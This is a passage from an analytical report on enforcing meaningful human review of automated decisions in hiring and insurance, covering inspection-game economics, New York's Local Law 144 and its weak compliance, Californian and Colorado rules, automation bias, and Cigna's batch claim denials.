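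The firm in the example moved to nominal review because the audit could measure approvals but not judgement. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, gave the standard account of this problem. A principal, such as an employer, wants an agent to do several things but can measure some of them better than others. Earlier theory had trouble explaining why employers so often pay fixed wages. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, fixed pay can make sense even when the employer can measure output well and workers respond strongly to incentives.

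In the simplest case, an agent divides attention between two tasks, and an hour on either is equally tiring. If an extra hour pays a1 on one task and a2 on the other, the agent does both only if a1 = a2, and otherwise puts every hour into the better-paid one. If the principal can't measure the second task, a2 is zero, so any positive a1 leads the agent to neglect that task entirely. If the second task matters enough, the principal does better by setting a1 to zero too and paying a fixed wage.

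A retailer that pays its recruiter per application cleared has set a1 high and a2 at zero, so it should expect the recruiter to spend two seconds on each name. A regulator that audits paperwork gives the retailer a similar incentive, because the retailer avoids fines through its records alone. If an extra euro spent on records cuts the retailer's expected fine by three euros, and an extra euro spent on reviewers' time cuts it by fifty cents, the retailer will put its whole compliance budget into records.

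The model's remedy doesn't carry over well to regulating firms. An employee on a fixed wage will still do some work, because some work is not unpleasant and idleness is dull. A firm that nobody checks has no comparable reason to spend €600,000 on reviewers. If the regulator stopped auditing records to avoid distorting the firm's effort, the invented firm would go back to omitting human review. The regulator has to find a way to measure judgement, which is why seeded cases are worth paying for even though a checklist is much cheaper.

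### Shavell on firms that cannot pay

Raising a fine beyond what a firm can pay does not deter it further. A party is judgment-proof if it can't pay in full what a court finds it owes. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) showed that such a party treats any liability above its assets as equal to them. For example, someone with $30,000 will take no more care to avoid a $100,000 liability than a $30,000 one.

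In the cost model, this means replacing F with the firm's assets whenever the assets are smaller. If the 100,000 applications go through a screening agency worth €1 million, real review pays only if p1 exceeds 59%. If the agency is worth less than €590,000, no fine or detection probability can make real review pay, because one year's saving exceeds everything the agency could lose. A big employer could exploit this by handing its screening to a thinly funded contractor.

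Shavell found the problem less pronounced under a negligence rule, where someone who takes due care owes nothing, than under strict liability, where they pay for any harm they cause. Human-involvement requirements resemble a negligence rule, since a firm that reviews properly owes no fine even if its reviewers make mistakes. A €5 million fine can therefore deter an agency worth only €1.2 million if p1 is at least 50%.

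He considers several remedies, including compulsory liability insurance, which works well if the insurer can see how careful the client is and adjust the premium. Otherwise, the client may take less care than before. An insurer of a screening agency would see the same log of approvals as the auditor, and the law would also have to let firms insure against such fines. Another remedy, a minimum asset requirement, keeps out firms that could afford the expected harm but not the worst case. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, repeats the warning about excluding parties with few assets.

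Extending liability to a related party with money seems more promising here. The employer has assets, chooses the agency and agrees the price per application. If it pays €0.50 per application for a review that costs €6, it should expect the agency to bypass the review. Shavell also lists direct safety regulation, which requires precautions before the activity begins and so doesn't depend on anyone's ability to pay afterwards. A cap on cases per reviewer would be one such precaution.

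### The inspection game

In the cost model, the firm treats the probability of detection as fixed. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, called this the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone. In practice, police and regulators respond to how often people break the law. Tsebelis argued that once a model includes this response, a larger penalty has no effect on the rate of violations.

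The invented firm can illustrate his derivation. Suppose an audit costs the regulator €20,000 and always exposes nominal review, and the regulator values a proved violation at €100,000. The €100,000 represents benefits such as public credit and career prospects, because the fine goes to the treasury. The table shows the firm's gain or loss compared with reviewing properly, and the regulator's compared with not auditing.

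| | Regulator audits | Regulator does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses nominal review | Firm −€4,410,000; regulator +€80,000 | Firm +€590,000; regulator €0 |
| Firm reviews properly | Firm €0; regulator −€20,000 | Firm €0; regulator €0 |

No cell of this table is stable. If the regulator always audits, the firm reviews properly, so the audits waste money and the regulator stops. The firm then starts clicking instead of reviewing, which gives the regulator a reason to audit again. The only equilibrium is in mixed strategies, where each side acts at random with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by changing.

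Let q be the probability of an audit and v the probability that the firm uses nominal review. The firm's expected gain from nominal review is €590,000 − q × €5,000,000, which is zero when q = 11.8%. The regulator's expected gain from an audit is v × €100,000 − €20,000, which is zero when v = 20%. So in equilibrium the regulator audits 11.8% of the time and the firm uses nominal review 20% of the time. The audit rate equals the firm's saving divided by the fine, and the violation rate equals the audit's cost divided by the regulator's reward. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) gives the same two ratios in general form.

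The fine appears only in the formula for the audit rate. If legislators double it to €10 million, the regulator audits 5.9% of the time and the firm still cheats 20% of the time. At first the larger fine deters firms from cheating. The regulator then finds fewer violations and moves its auditors to other work, firms notice, and violations climb back to 20%. The regulator then catches half as many of them as before.

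*The Effect of Fines on Regulated Industries* (Tsebelis, 1991) applied the argument to firms and the agencies that supervise them. The argument implies that legislators who want fewer violations should change the regulator's payoffs. If cheaper log analysis cut the cost of an audit to €10,000, the violation rate would fall to 10%. Weak audits would raise the rate. A paperwork audit that exposes nominal review only 4% of the time is worth at most €4,000 to a regulator looking for nominal review, so at €20,000 each, such audits would never be worth doing for that purpose, and every firm would choose nominal review.

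Much depends on the assumption that the regulator gets nothing from a bigger fine. If officials enjoy announcing large fines, or if the agency keeps part of the money, doubling the fine might also double the regulator's reward, which would halve the violation rate.

### The commitment reply

The paradox disappears if the regulator can fix its audit rate in advance. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, showed that penalties affect behaviour again when the policy-maker moves first. Suppose a regulator responsible for 2,000 firms like the invented one announces in January that it will pick 240 of them (12%) by lottery and audit them regardless of what it finds elsewhere. Bypassing review would then save each firm €590,000 but carry an expected fine of €600,000, so they all review properly.

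Without the announcement, the same regulator would audit about 236 firms, and about 400 would cheat. With four more audits and a believable promise, no firm would cheat. Game theorists call this kind of commitment inspector leadership. In *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014), an inspector who commits in advance follows the same random schedule as one who doesn't, but the inspected party obeys the law as long as inspections remain.

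The size of the fine also matters again. If it doubles from €5 million to €10 million, 120 audits are enough to stop every firm from bypassing human review, and the regulator saves €2.4 million. If the regulator has money for only 120 audits, every firm bypasses review at the lower fine and none do at the higher one.

Tsebelis anticipated part of this in 1989, arguing that his result survives even if the police move first, because they will want to cut back once violations stop. That argument assumes the police are free to change their minds, so it doesn't apply to police who have committed to a policy. *Penalty and Crime* (Tsebelis 1993) defended the original result with two further models, one with more strategies and one in which both sides lack information about each other.

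The disagreement is about whether a regulator can keep auditing when it finds no violations. If a year's 240 audits cost €4.8 million and all come back clean, somebody will propose cutting the budget. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), in *Inspection Games*, consider leadership a natural fit for inspectors, who can announce a plan and stick to it, whereas a firm can hardly announce that it intends to break the law. But sticking to the plan probably needs some support, such as a statutory audit quota or a multi-year contract with outside auditors. A regulator that only publishes its intentions is closer to the police in Tsebelis's game.

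In von Stengel's game, the inspector has a limited number of inspections and the inspected party can count them. Once they run out, the inspected party breaks the law whenever it would benefit. A regulator that promises to audit every firm exactly once in each five-year period would create the same problem, because a firm audited in the first year could safely rubber-stamp decisions for the next four. The regulator can avoid this by drawing firms at random each quarter and keeping recently audited firms in the draw.

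Committing to enforcement in advance also has a drawback. *Commitment versus Flexibility in Enforcement Games* (Leshem and Tabbach, 2012) compares a regulator that fixes its effort in advance with one that first sees how serious the violation is. The committed regulator deters more directly but spends more than the remaining violations justify. When catching the offender also repairs some of the harm, waiting can be better, for instance if the sanction is low. An insurer can pay a wrongly denied claim later, though that does little for a patient who went without treatment. A rejected job applicant rarely gets the job later. Waiting also requires the regulator to see the violation, and nominal review looks like compliance. For hiring at least, the argument for committing in advance seems stronger.

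### How fragile the paradox is

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen found that, even when the regulator can't commit itself, penalties are irrelevant only if choices come in discrete steps and the change in payoffs is small. In *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices*, Franckx (2002) looked at such a regulator and individuals who choose among several levels of spending on compliance. Small changes in fines had no effect on how often individuals chose each level, but large changes could alter which levels they chose between.

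Review time can range from two seconds to ten minutes or more, so this version fits human review better than one with only two choices, reading or clicking. If the fine for a ten-second review is sufficiently larger than the fine for a five-minute one, firms might move from the first to the second, even if they never reach ten minutes. Franckx also finds that if an inspection costs more than the regulator gains from catching even the worst offender, the regulator never inspects and firms spend nothing on compliance, whatever the fine.

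Ishikawa and Fontanari changed the setting in another way, by simulating finite groups of citizens and inspectors who copy their more successful peers. In these simulations, high penalties did suppress violations, and so did penalties barely above the gain from the offence, but penalties in between gave the worst outcomes. When inspectors were very rare compared with citizens, the penalty again made no difference, and the outcome depended on how common violations were at the start. This last result is a poor forecast for regulators, even though they usually have far more firms than they can audit, because a regulator is a single organisation that can plan, and its inspectors don't set policy by imitating one another.

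### Errors, norms, reputation and managers

The cost formulas count avoiding the fine as the only benefit of real review, but real review also prevents mistakes, some of which cost the firm money. A careful reviewer who cuts wrong decisions from 40 to 20 per thousand would prevent 2,000 errors a year at the invented firm. Since real review costs €490,000 more than nominal review, it pays for itself if each prevented error saves the firm more than €245. A lender that turns away a good borrower may lose more than that in interest, but a retailer that rejects one of several good warehouse applicants loses almost nothing.

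Correcting errors can cost a health insurer money. Suppose real review overturns 2,000 wrong denials a year and each claim is worth €500. The insurer then pays €1 million a year in claims on top of the reviewers' wages, and the p1 needed to make real review worthwhile rises from 11.8% to 31.8%.

Some reviewers have professional norms against rubber-stamping. Becker's theory allows for this through a catch-all variable that includes a person's willingness to commit an illegal act, and *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) adds social norms to the inspection game. A doctor might demand extra pay to sign files unread, which raises n, or report the firm, which raises p1. A temporary recruiter with no professional body is less likely to do either.

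Many firms may never weigh the fine against the saving from bypassing human review. Most of the employers in the ICO's recruitment review thought their tools only supported human decisions, so they had no reason to make that comparison. Explaining the rule clearly might change their conduct more than a larger fine would.

Bad publicity adds to the cost of the fine, but only if the bypass is discovered, so the firm multiplies that cost by p1 as well. At a 2% detection probability, the publicity would have to cost €24.5 million on top of the €5 million fine before real review became the cheapest option. A consumer brand might conceivably lose that much, but a screening contractor whose clients chose it for its low price probably wouldn't.

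The person who decides how much time reviewers get is usually a manager, whose gains and losses differ from the firm's. Suppose the manager would earn a €20,000 bonus for the money saved by bypassing review, and would lose €300,000 in future earnings if the regulator proved the bypass. A risk-neutral manager would go ahead if the chance of that were below 6.7%. Most people are risk-averse when their career is at stake, so some managers will pay for real review even when bypass would be cheaper for the firm. Delay makes managers more willing to bypass review, because they may have moved to another employer by the time a court rules. In *OQ v Land Hessen*, more than five years passed between the complaint and the CJEU's ruling.

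Shavell suggests criminal liability for people who would not be deterred by losing their assets, while noting that prison is costly for society. Sanctions on managers would at least fall on the people who set the review quotas, but a regulator would have to prove who set them, and the log records only which recruiter clicked.

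## Escaping the rule by calling the tool advisory

The firm in the cost model accepts that the rule applies and looks for the cheapest way to break it. A firm can often save more by arguing that the rule doesn't apply, since it then needs no reviewers, logs or faked review times. Many laws leave room for this argument because they cover a tool only if it plays a large enough part in the decision. The firm decides how large that part is, and outsiders usually have only the firm's account of it.

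New York City's Local Law 144 on automated hiring tools is the best-studied law with a threshold of this kind. It requires employers to have their tools audited for race and sex bias, but it does not require a person to review anything. Human involvement matters only because it determines which tools the law covers, so an employer that says its recruiters make the decisions can skip the audit.

### The three-part test

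The City Council passed the law in late 2021, and the city began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. It covers software that uses machine learning or similar statistical methods to "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion. Under the city's rules, software does so if the employer uses its simplified output, such as a score or ranking, in one of three ways:

1. The employer relies on the output alone.
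2. The employer weighs the output with other criteria and gives it more weight than any of them.
3. The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached from other factors, including a person's judgement.

All three describe the employer's conduct, so two employers can rent the same product and only one of them be covered.

Suppose an employer gives the software's score a weight of 45% and the recruiter's own rating 55%. The score is neither the only criterion nor the heaviest, so the first two tests don't apply. If automation bias leads the recruiter to look at the score first and copy it, the score decides every application, although the written weights are still 45 and 55. The third test doesn't apply either, because it requires the score to overrule the recruiter, and a recruiter who copies the score never disagrees with it. An employer could also split the output into a skills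 score and a "fit" score, each weighted 30%, against 40% for the recruiter. Read literally, the second test would then miss a tool that supplies 60% of the decision.

An investigator who watched the copying could argue that the employer relied on the score alone in practice. The employer would point to its written weights, and the city would need evidence from inside the firm to rebut that defense.

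Opponents of this wording predicted the problem. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, analysed the 46 public comments from the last consultation round, in January 2023. Civil society groups often asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" criterion because employers could use it to declare themselves out of scope. Industry commenters wanted to keep it, and the city did. Some of the paper's authors had submitted comments themselves, so they were not neutral observers.

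### What a covered employer must do

*Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, explains that an independent auditor must have examined the tool within the past year. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, or how often it scores them above the median, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool advances 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.45/0.60, or 0.75.

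The employer must then post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require an employer to repair or abandon a tool after a bad result, though other laws against discrimination still apply. An employer that breaks the rules faces a fine of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

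The law covers screening at every stage of hiring, but it protects only people who have applied for a specific position, so an employer may use unaudited software to search a CV database and decide whom to invite. The vendor has no duty to arrange an audit, and the auditor need not check how much weight recruiters give the score. Even a thorough bias audit therefore doesn't test whether an employer has described its process truthfully.

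### Null compliance

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched in autumn 2023 for the documents that employers were supposed to post. They covered a random sample of 391 employers, drawn mostly from those that hire Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking through its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages as a job seeker might. The researchers then checked the students' findings and asked employers to correct any errors.

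The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices about the use of a tool. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice, or about 5% in each case. The sample leans towards professional jobs, and because the students did not apply for any, they would have missed notices emailed to applicants. Even so, 5% is very low if automated screening is as common as employer surveys suggest.

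The researchers could not tell how many of the other 373 employers had broken the law. Some might not use such a tool, or might have decided that theirs falls outside the three-part test. Others might never have heard of the law, still be looking for an auditor, or have chosen not to post their audit. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider sees no evidence of compliance but cannot conclude that the employer broke the law, because only the employer knows whether the law applies.

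A firm that escapes the rule by calling its hiring tool advisory is in a nearly ideal position, because its website looks exactly like that of a firm with no hiring software.

Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, emailed the employers on the researchers' behalf. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs, which is a lawful way to avoid the audit. The students found some employers saying on their websites that they did not rely solely on automated tools, which is not enough to escape the second and third tests. Another employer posted a full bias audit under a disclaimer that its tool was not really covered.

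### Why a lawyer might advise against publishing

Publishing an audit can cost an employer more than the fine for withholding it. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb used by American regulators, an impact ratio below 0.8 suggests that a selection method may discriminate unlawfully. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law, would normally learn an employer's ratio only after a complaint. An employer that follows Local Law 144 publishes the ratio on its website, where the EEOC and claimants' lawyers can read it. No federal safe harbour protects employers that do so.

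A single violation at $1,500 a day costs at most $547,500 a year, and Wright and colleagues note that discrimination claims can cost much more. The maximum may be higher, because the law doesn't specify whether to count violations by tool, applicant or job advertisement. But there is hardly any enforcement, so an employer with a poor result has an obvious reason not to publish it.

The published results fit this account. Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that the students found, only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the audit. Before the students began their search, one employer had taken down a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer didn't answer the researchers'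 questions, and it may simply have stopped using the tool.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) compiled a larger collection, with every bias audit they could find up to early November 2024, for a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This doesn't contradict the nine in 386, because an audit contains many ratios, but it shows that some employers publish unfavorable results. Fear of litigation probably explains some of the missing audits, and a belief that the law doesn't apply may explain more.

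### Inside the audits

Interviews by Groves and colleagues help explain how employers reach that belief. The researchers spoke to 17 experts and practitioners, mostly people who perform or support the audits, between July 2023 and January 2024. Many complained that the law left its scope too open to interpretation. One described a "first hurdle" with new clients, who asked whether an audit was a good use of resources. The researchers infer from auditors' experience and the small number of published reports that most companies considered their tools exempt, though auditors earn more if the law covers more firms. Replies to Consumer Reports also suggest that companies considered their tools exempt, but only 26 employers answered.

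The audits that employers did commission varied in quality. For some early audits, employers used another department of their own company and treated it as independent. One client had no data on applicants' sex and assumed an even split because the national population is about half female. An auditor remarked that the rules gave so little guidance on choosing data that anyone acting in bad faith could pick rows that gave excellent results.

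Gerchick and colleagues found similar weaknesses in the published documents. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, and in several the unknown applicants outnumbered the known ones. The researchers calculated that 70% of the impact ratios could fall below 0.8 if all the unknown applicants belonged to whichever group was being examined, or 28% under the milder assumption that they resembled the known applicants. Some audits used invented test data, including scores from a random number generator, which don't show how a tool treats real people.

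Employers must repeat the audit every year they use the tool, but the researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. The other employers may have broken the law, dropped the tool or decided the law had never covered them.

### The city's enforcement

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's report, published in December 2025, judged the enforcement ineffective. The department had found one problem in 32 companies' bias audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits.

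All 32 companies had already published an audit, and the city took their names from lists compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The 17 potential violations concerned matters such as audit quality, auditor independence and the posting of results. A company that called its tool advisory and published nothing could not have been among the 32. Both reviews therefore measured how well the city checked firms that admitted the law covered them, which are the firms least likely to be avoiding it.

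The city relied on complaints to find the rest, and received very few. The Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 information line posing as complainants, and operators misdirected 75% of the calls. One operator told a caller to take the complaint to the employer. Better call handling would help only a little, because applicants cannot see how much weight an employer gives a score and so have nothing specific to report.

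The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but under null compliance it would not expect to see any. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt, whose firm, DCI Consulting, performs bias audits under the law. It agreed to interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools, which could expose a recruiter who copies the score. But it refused to create a process for finding violators without a complaint or to study why complaints were so rare, citing a lack of resources.

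The department has since gained resources. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026), published in late November, describes ten months under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The mayor plans to add 71 posts to a staff of 450. In September Levine announced a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. The department has also issued a policy statement warning firms about harmful uses of algorithms. The largest case WilmerHale describes is a $131.5 million settlement with DoorDash over delivery workers' pay.

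None of these steps changes the three-part test. An employer can still avoid the law by making sure that its managers play the predominant role, as the law firm Fisher Phillips explains in *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*. The article also describes bills in the state legislature that would close this loophole.

### "Decision support" in Britain

Most employers in the ICO's recruitment review also thought their tools only supported human decisions. Nobody could check such a claim in New York, but the ICO asked the employers how they used the tools and concluded that many were probably wrong.

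The British threshold depends on what the reviewer did, so an employer that calls its tool advisory still has to show that somebody weighed the tool's advice. Britain's rules on automated decisions still cover the retailer, despite its recruiter's involvement. In New York, the same employer could be outside Local Law 144 if its written policy gave the recruiter's opinion more weight than the tool's output.

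The ICO also wrote to 16 organisations. A letter imposes no penalty, but it makes it harder for the recipient to claim later that it didn't know the rule. That may be enough to bring employers who had honestly misread the rule into compliance.

### Looking at the effect of a score

In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice similarly considered how lenders used the agency's score rather than relying on the agency's description of it. In recruitment, this reasoning could make a software vendor responsible for a ranking that employers follow closely, whereas New York places no audit duty on the vendor.

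The court set no percentage for how heavily others must rely on a score. The near-automatic refusals in that case are persuasive evidence of reliance because lenders accept many applicants. Similar refusals would be much weaker evidence in hiring. If 1,000 people apply for ten jobs, an employer that ignores the software's ranking would still reject about 99% of the lower-ranked half, because it rejects about 99% of all applicants.

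A regulator can look at where the ten hires fell in the software's ranking. An employer that ignored the ranking would hire about five from the lower half, and the chance that all ten came from the upper half would be roughly 1 in 1,000. If all ten did, the employer could still say that its recruiters read every application and agreed with the software because both were good at spotting qualified people. Outcomes alone cannot rule this out, so the regulator also needs to know what the recruiters saw and when.

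### California's definition of involvement

California's privacy regulations still set a threshold based on the person's role in the decision, but they define what that person has to do. The rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) apply from 1 January 2027 to businesses that use it for significant decisions, including hiring and firing. They require notice and, with exceptions for employers, a right to opt out. They cover only technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output to decide without human involvement.

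Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology* quotes the definition, which counts a reviewer as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, "review and analyze" it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision based on that analysis. The retailer's recruiter might meet the first and third conditions, but could hardly meet the second in two seconds.

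In its comments on an earlier draft, CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, argued that the opt-out should cover only significant decisions made without human involvement. The final rules adopt that limit, with conditions. A firm can avoid the rules by providing real human review, which is presumably what the regulator wants. But the firm still judges whether its reviewers qualify, so to check this the regulator would need the sort of records the ICO asks for in its guidance.

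Two other Californian measures treat the person's role differently. National Law Review's *US Employers Face Evolving State Obligations for Human Resources AI* reports that the state's employment discrimination rules, in force since October 2025, require no particular level of human involvement. They apply even to a system that only facilitates a decision, so an employer can't avoid them by calling the tool advisory. From July 2027, the No Robo Bosses Act will forbid employers to discipline or dismiss someone solely on the output of an automated system. An employer that relies "primarily" on the output must have a person corroborate it with supporting information. An employer may be able to avoid this requirement by saying that the output was only its second most important reason.

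### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's law goes further than California's rules because it has no general exclusion for decisions that a person reviews. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), due to take effect on 1 January 2027, applies when a tool's output "materially influences" a decision about matters such as employment, credit, insurance or health care. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people.

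After the decision, a rejected applicant has the right to ask for reconsideration by a person who has the training and authority to override it, considers the relevant primary evidence and "does not default to the system output". The last condition comes close to a statutory ban on rubber-stamping. But the employer owes this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and an employer with 3,600 rejections may argue that it can't afford to reconsider many of them.

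The Attorney General's draft rules address the problem of proving influence. National Law Review's *Colorado Seeks Input on Proposed AI Regs Ahead of Rulemaking Hearing* (2026) describes one of two options in the August draft. It would presume that a tool materially influenced a decision if its output concerned the applicant, the decision-maker saw it, and the outcome matched it. An employer could rebut this by showing, for example, that the recruiter recorded an independent judgement before seeing the score.

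This would put the burden of proof on the party that holds the evidence. It would also reward employers for having recruiters rate applicants before seeing the software's score, so that they cannot copy it. An employer could try to fake this by having recruiters enter a rating after a one-second glance, but the log would contain thousands of hurried ratings, which would probably disagree with the software much more often than those of a recruiter who rubber-stamps its scores.

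The Attorney General's office revised the draft on 6 October. The new test of influence is closer to California's but keeps a rebuttable presumption, according to National Law Review's *Revised Draft Rules for the Colorado ADMT Act and Conversational AI Act* (2026). The revised draft was open for further comment, with a hearing set for 26 October, and the act requires final rules by 1 January 2027. A lawsuit by the AI company xAI could stop the state from enforcing the act, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026).

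| Rule | What brings a tool within the rule | Does human review take it outside? |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | The employer relies on the output alone, gives it the most weight or lets it overrule other conclusions | Yes, if the employer gives the reviewer's view at least equal weight and the output overrules nobody |
| EU, Article 22 after SCHUFA | The decision is solely automated, including a score on which others draw strongly | Yes, if the reviewer has real influence |
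| UK, Article 22A | No meaningful human involvement | Yes, if the involvement is meaningful |
| California, ADMT rules (from January 2027) | The business decides without human involvement | Yes, if the reviewer meets three conditions |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 (from January 2027) | The output materially influences the decision | Not automatically; the employer may argue that the output had no material influence |

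### The employers' case

Employers can fairly complain that the tests are hard to apply. Few recruiters assign a percentage to each thing they consider, so an employer asked whether a score outweighs every other criterion may have no true answer. A company that hires in several states must also ask whether the same score replaces human judgement in California, has more than a trivial influence in Colorado and is a "substantial factor" in Connecticut. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that Connecticut's new law uses that phrase. *Colorado's Proposed ADMT Rules* (2026), a law firm commentary in Mondaq, objected that the August draft left it unclear when a tool materially influences a decision. Even New York's auditors, who would gain from a broad law, found the scope of the law there confusing.

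Employers have a stronger complaint about legal exposure. Local Law 144 requires them to publish figures that may help someone sue them, while employers that publish nothing face few consequences. Employers may also be unable to get the data. Groves and colleagues heard that vendors often hold the data an auditor needs and resist sharing it, sometimes citing non-disclosure agreements, although the law can fine only the employer. A safe harbour for employers that publish a bad result and then fix the tool would weaken the incentive not to publish, though applicants harmed in the meantime might lose a legal claim.

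Many tools also only assist human decisions. Software that schedules interviews, for example, doesn't choose among candidates. Neither Wright and colleagues nor Groves and colleagues knew of a product that fully replaced human discretion in hiring. Some of the 23 employers that declared themselves exempt were therefore probably right, and requiring them all to commission audits would waste money on harmless software.

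The argument that a tool is only advisory is weaker for software that ranks or scores people. A recruiter with 3,600 applications and one afternoon will start at the top of the list and may never reach the bottom, even if the policy leaves the decision to the recruiter. Colorado's act draws roughly this line. It excludes tools that only summarise, organise or present information for human review, and lists ranking and scoring among the ways an output can influence a decision. An employer could still describe ranking as organising applications, but it would have to explain why nobody at the bottom of the list got an interview.

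## Reviews that are recorded but involve little judgement

An employer that accepts that the law covers its hiring tool must have someone review the output, but a review can be complete on paper without changing any decision. Suppose again that a system decides 1,000 cases and gets 40 wrong. A reviewer who catches every error agrees with the system 960 times, and a reviewer who never looks agrees 1,000 times. In those 960 cases, both leave the same record: a name, a time and an approval. Their records differ only in the 40 wrong cases, which nobody has marked.

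Some firms set up their reviews to work this way. At others it happens although the managers and reviewers mean well.

### Why reviewers stop exercising judgement

Automation bias leads reviewers to fail to act when the system raises no alert, or to follow its advice when other evidence contradicts it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews research in which the bias survived both training and explicit instructions to check the system. Police officers in London who checked the matches from a live face recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they actually were. Explanations of the output, which several policies recommend as a remedy, can lead people to trust wrong advice more.

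The bias can also affect people who think hard about each case. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, judges, law students and members of the public who saw a risk score gave more weight to risk and less to everything else. They did not notice this, so if asked, they would have sincerely said that they had exercised their own judgement.

Even a reviewer without this bias can miss most errors when the caseload is heavy. Spending five minutes on each application, the retailer's recruiter could read 96 of the 3,600 in an eight-hour day and would have to approve the rest unread. Those 96 applicants would get a real review, but the recruiter would catch few more errors in total than by reading nothing.

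Productivity targets have a similar effect, but they look more reasonable because they allow some time for each case. In 2024 ProPublica described dashboards that the health insurer Cigna used in early 2022 to track its doctors. The dashboards listed four minutes for a prior authorisation (advance approval of a treatment) and four and a half minutes for a hospital discharge decision. Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director, recalled colleagues complaining that they couldn't do the cases well in that time.

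A target for the average time also discourages doctors from spending longer on hard cases. A doctor who spends 20 minutes on one file under a four-minute target has to make up 16 minutes, for instance by handling the next eight files in two minutes each.

Firms can discourage reviewers from disagreeing with an algorithm without disciplining anyone. Some agencies require staff to write a justification and get a supervisor's approval before overriding an algorithm, and Green lists this requirement among the safeguards researchers should evaluate. It might stop careless overrides, but it also makes agreeing easier than overriding. If agreeing takes one minute and overriding takes ten, a reviewer with an hour left can agree with 60 recommendations or override six. A firm could reduce this imbalance by also requiring reasons for a random sample of agreements.

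Reviewers also lose skill when they stop doing the work themselves. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because the more a system does, the less practice its operator gets in handling its failures. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, connect her argument to recent studies that found weaker critical thinking and less vigilance among people who use AI heavily. Some of this evidence is preliminary and comes from tasks such as essay writing, which may not resemble claims review. The risk seems greatest for new staff, who may never learn to do the job without the tool. After several years of review in name only, a firm may therefore no longer employ anyone who could review the cases properly.

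### Cigna's batch denials

American health insurers decide whether a treatment was medically necessary, and regulators expect a doctor to make that judgement. For some claims, Cigna's doctors used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". In 2023 ProPublica published former employees' accounts of how it worked. The software compared the test or treatment on a claim with the diagnoses for which Cigna considered it acceptable, and flagged any mismatch. A company doctor then signed off on the denials in batches without opening the patients' records. One former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

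Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, according to Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, which summarises ProPublica's findings. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, or about 100 hours in total. At the four minutes allotted to a prior authorisation on Cigna's dashboards, the same claims would have taken 20,000 hours, the work of about 57 full-time doctors over the two months.

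Cigna rejects this portrayal, describing the reporting as full of factual errors and PxDx as a simple process for paying doctors faster for common services. In its formal reply to a class action in California, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted having used it for cheap, high-volume tests and treatments, both to speed up payment and to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

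Part of Cigna's defence is reasonable. If a plan covers a laboratory test only for certain diagnoses, comparing two codes is a clerical job, and a doctor who spent four minutes on it would probably reach the same answer. But medical necessity can depend on facts that the codes leave out, such as an earlier test result or an unusual symptom. Whether or not PxDx counts as an algorithm, a doctor who doesn't open the file has only the information the software has already processed, and so has nothing further to judge.

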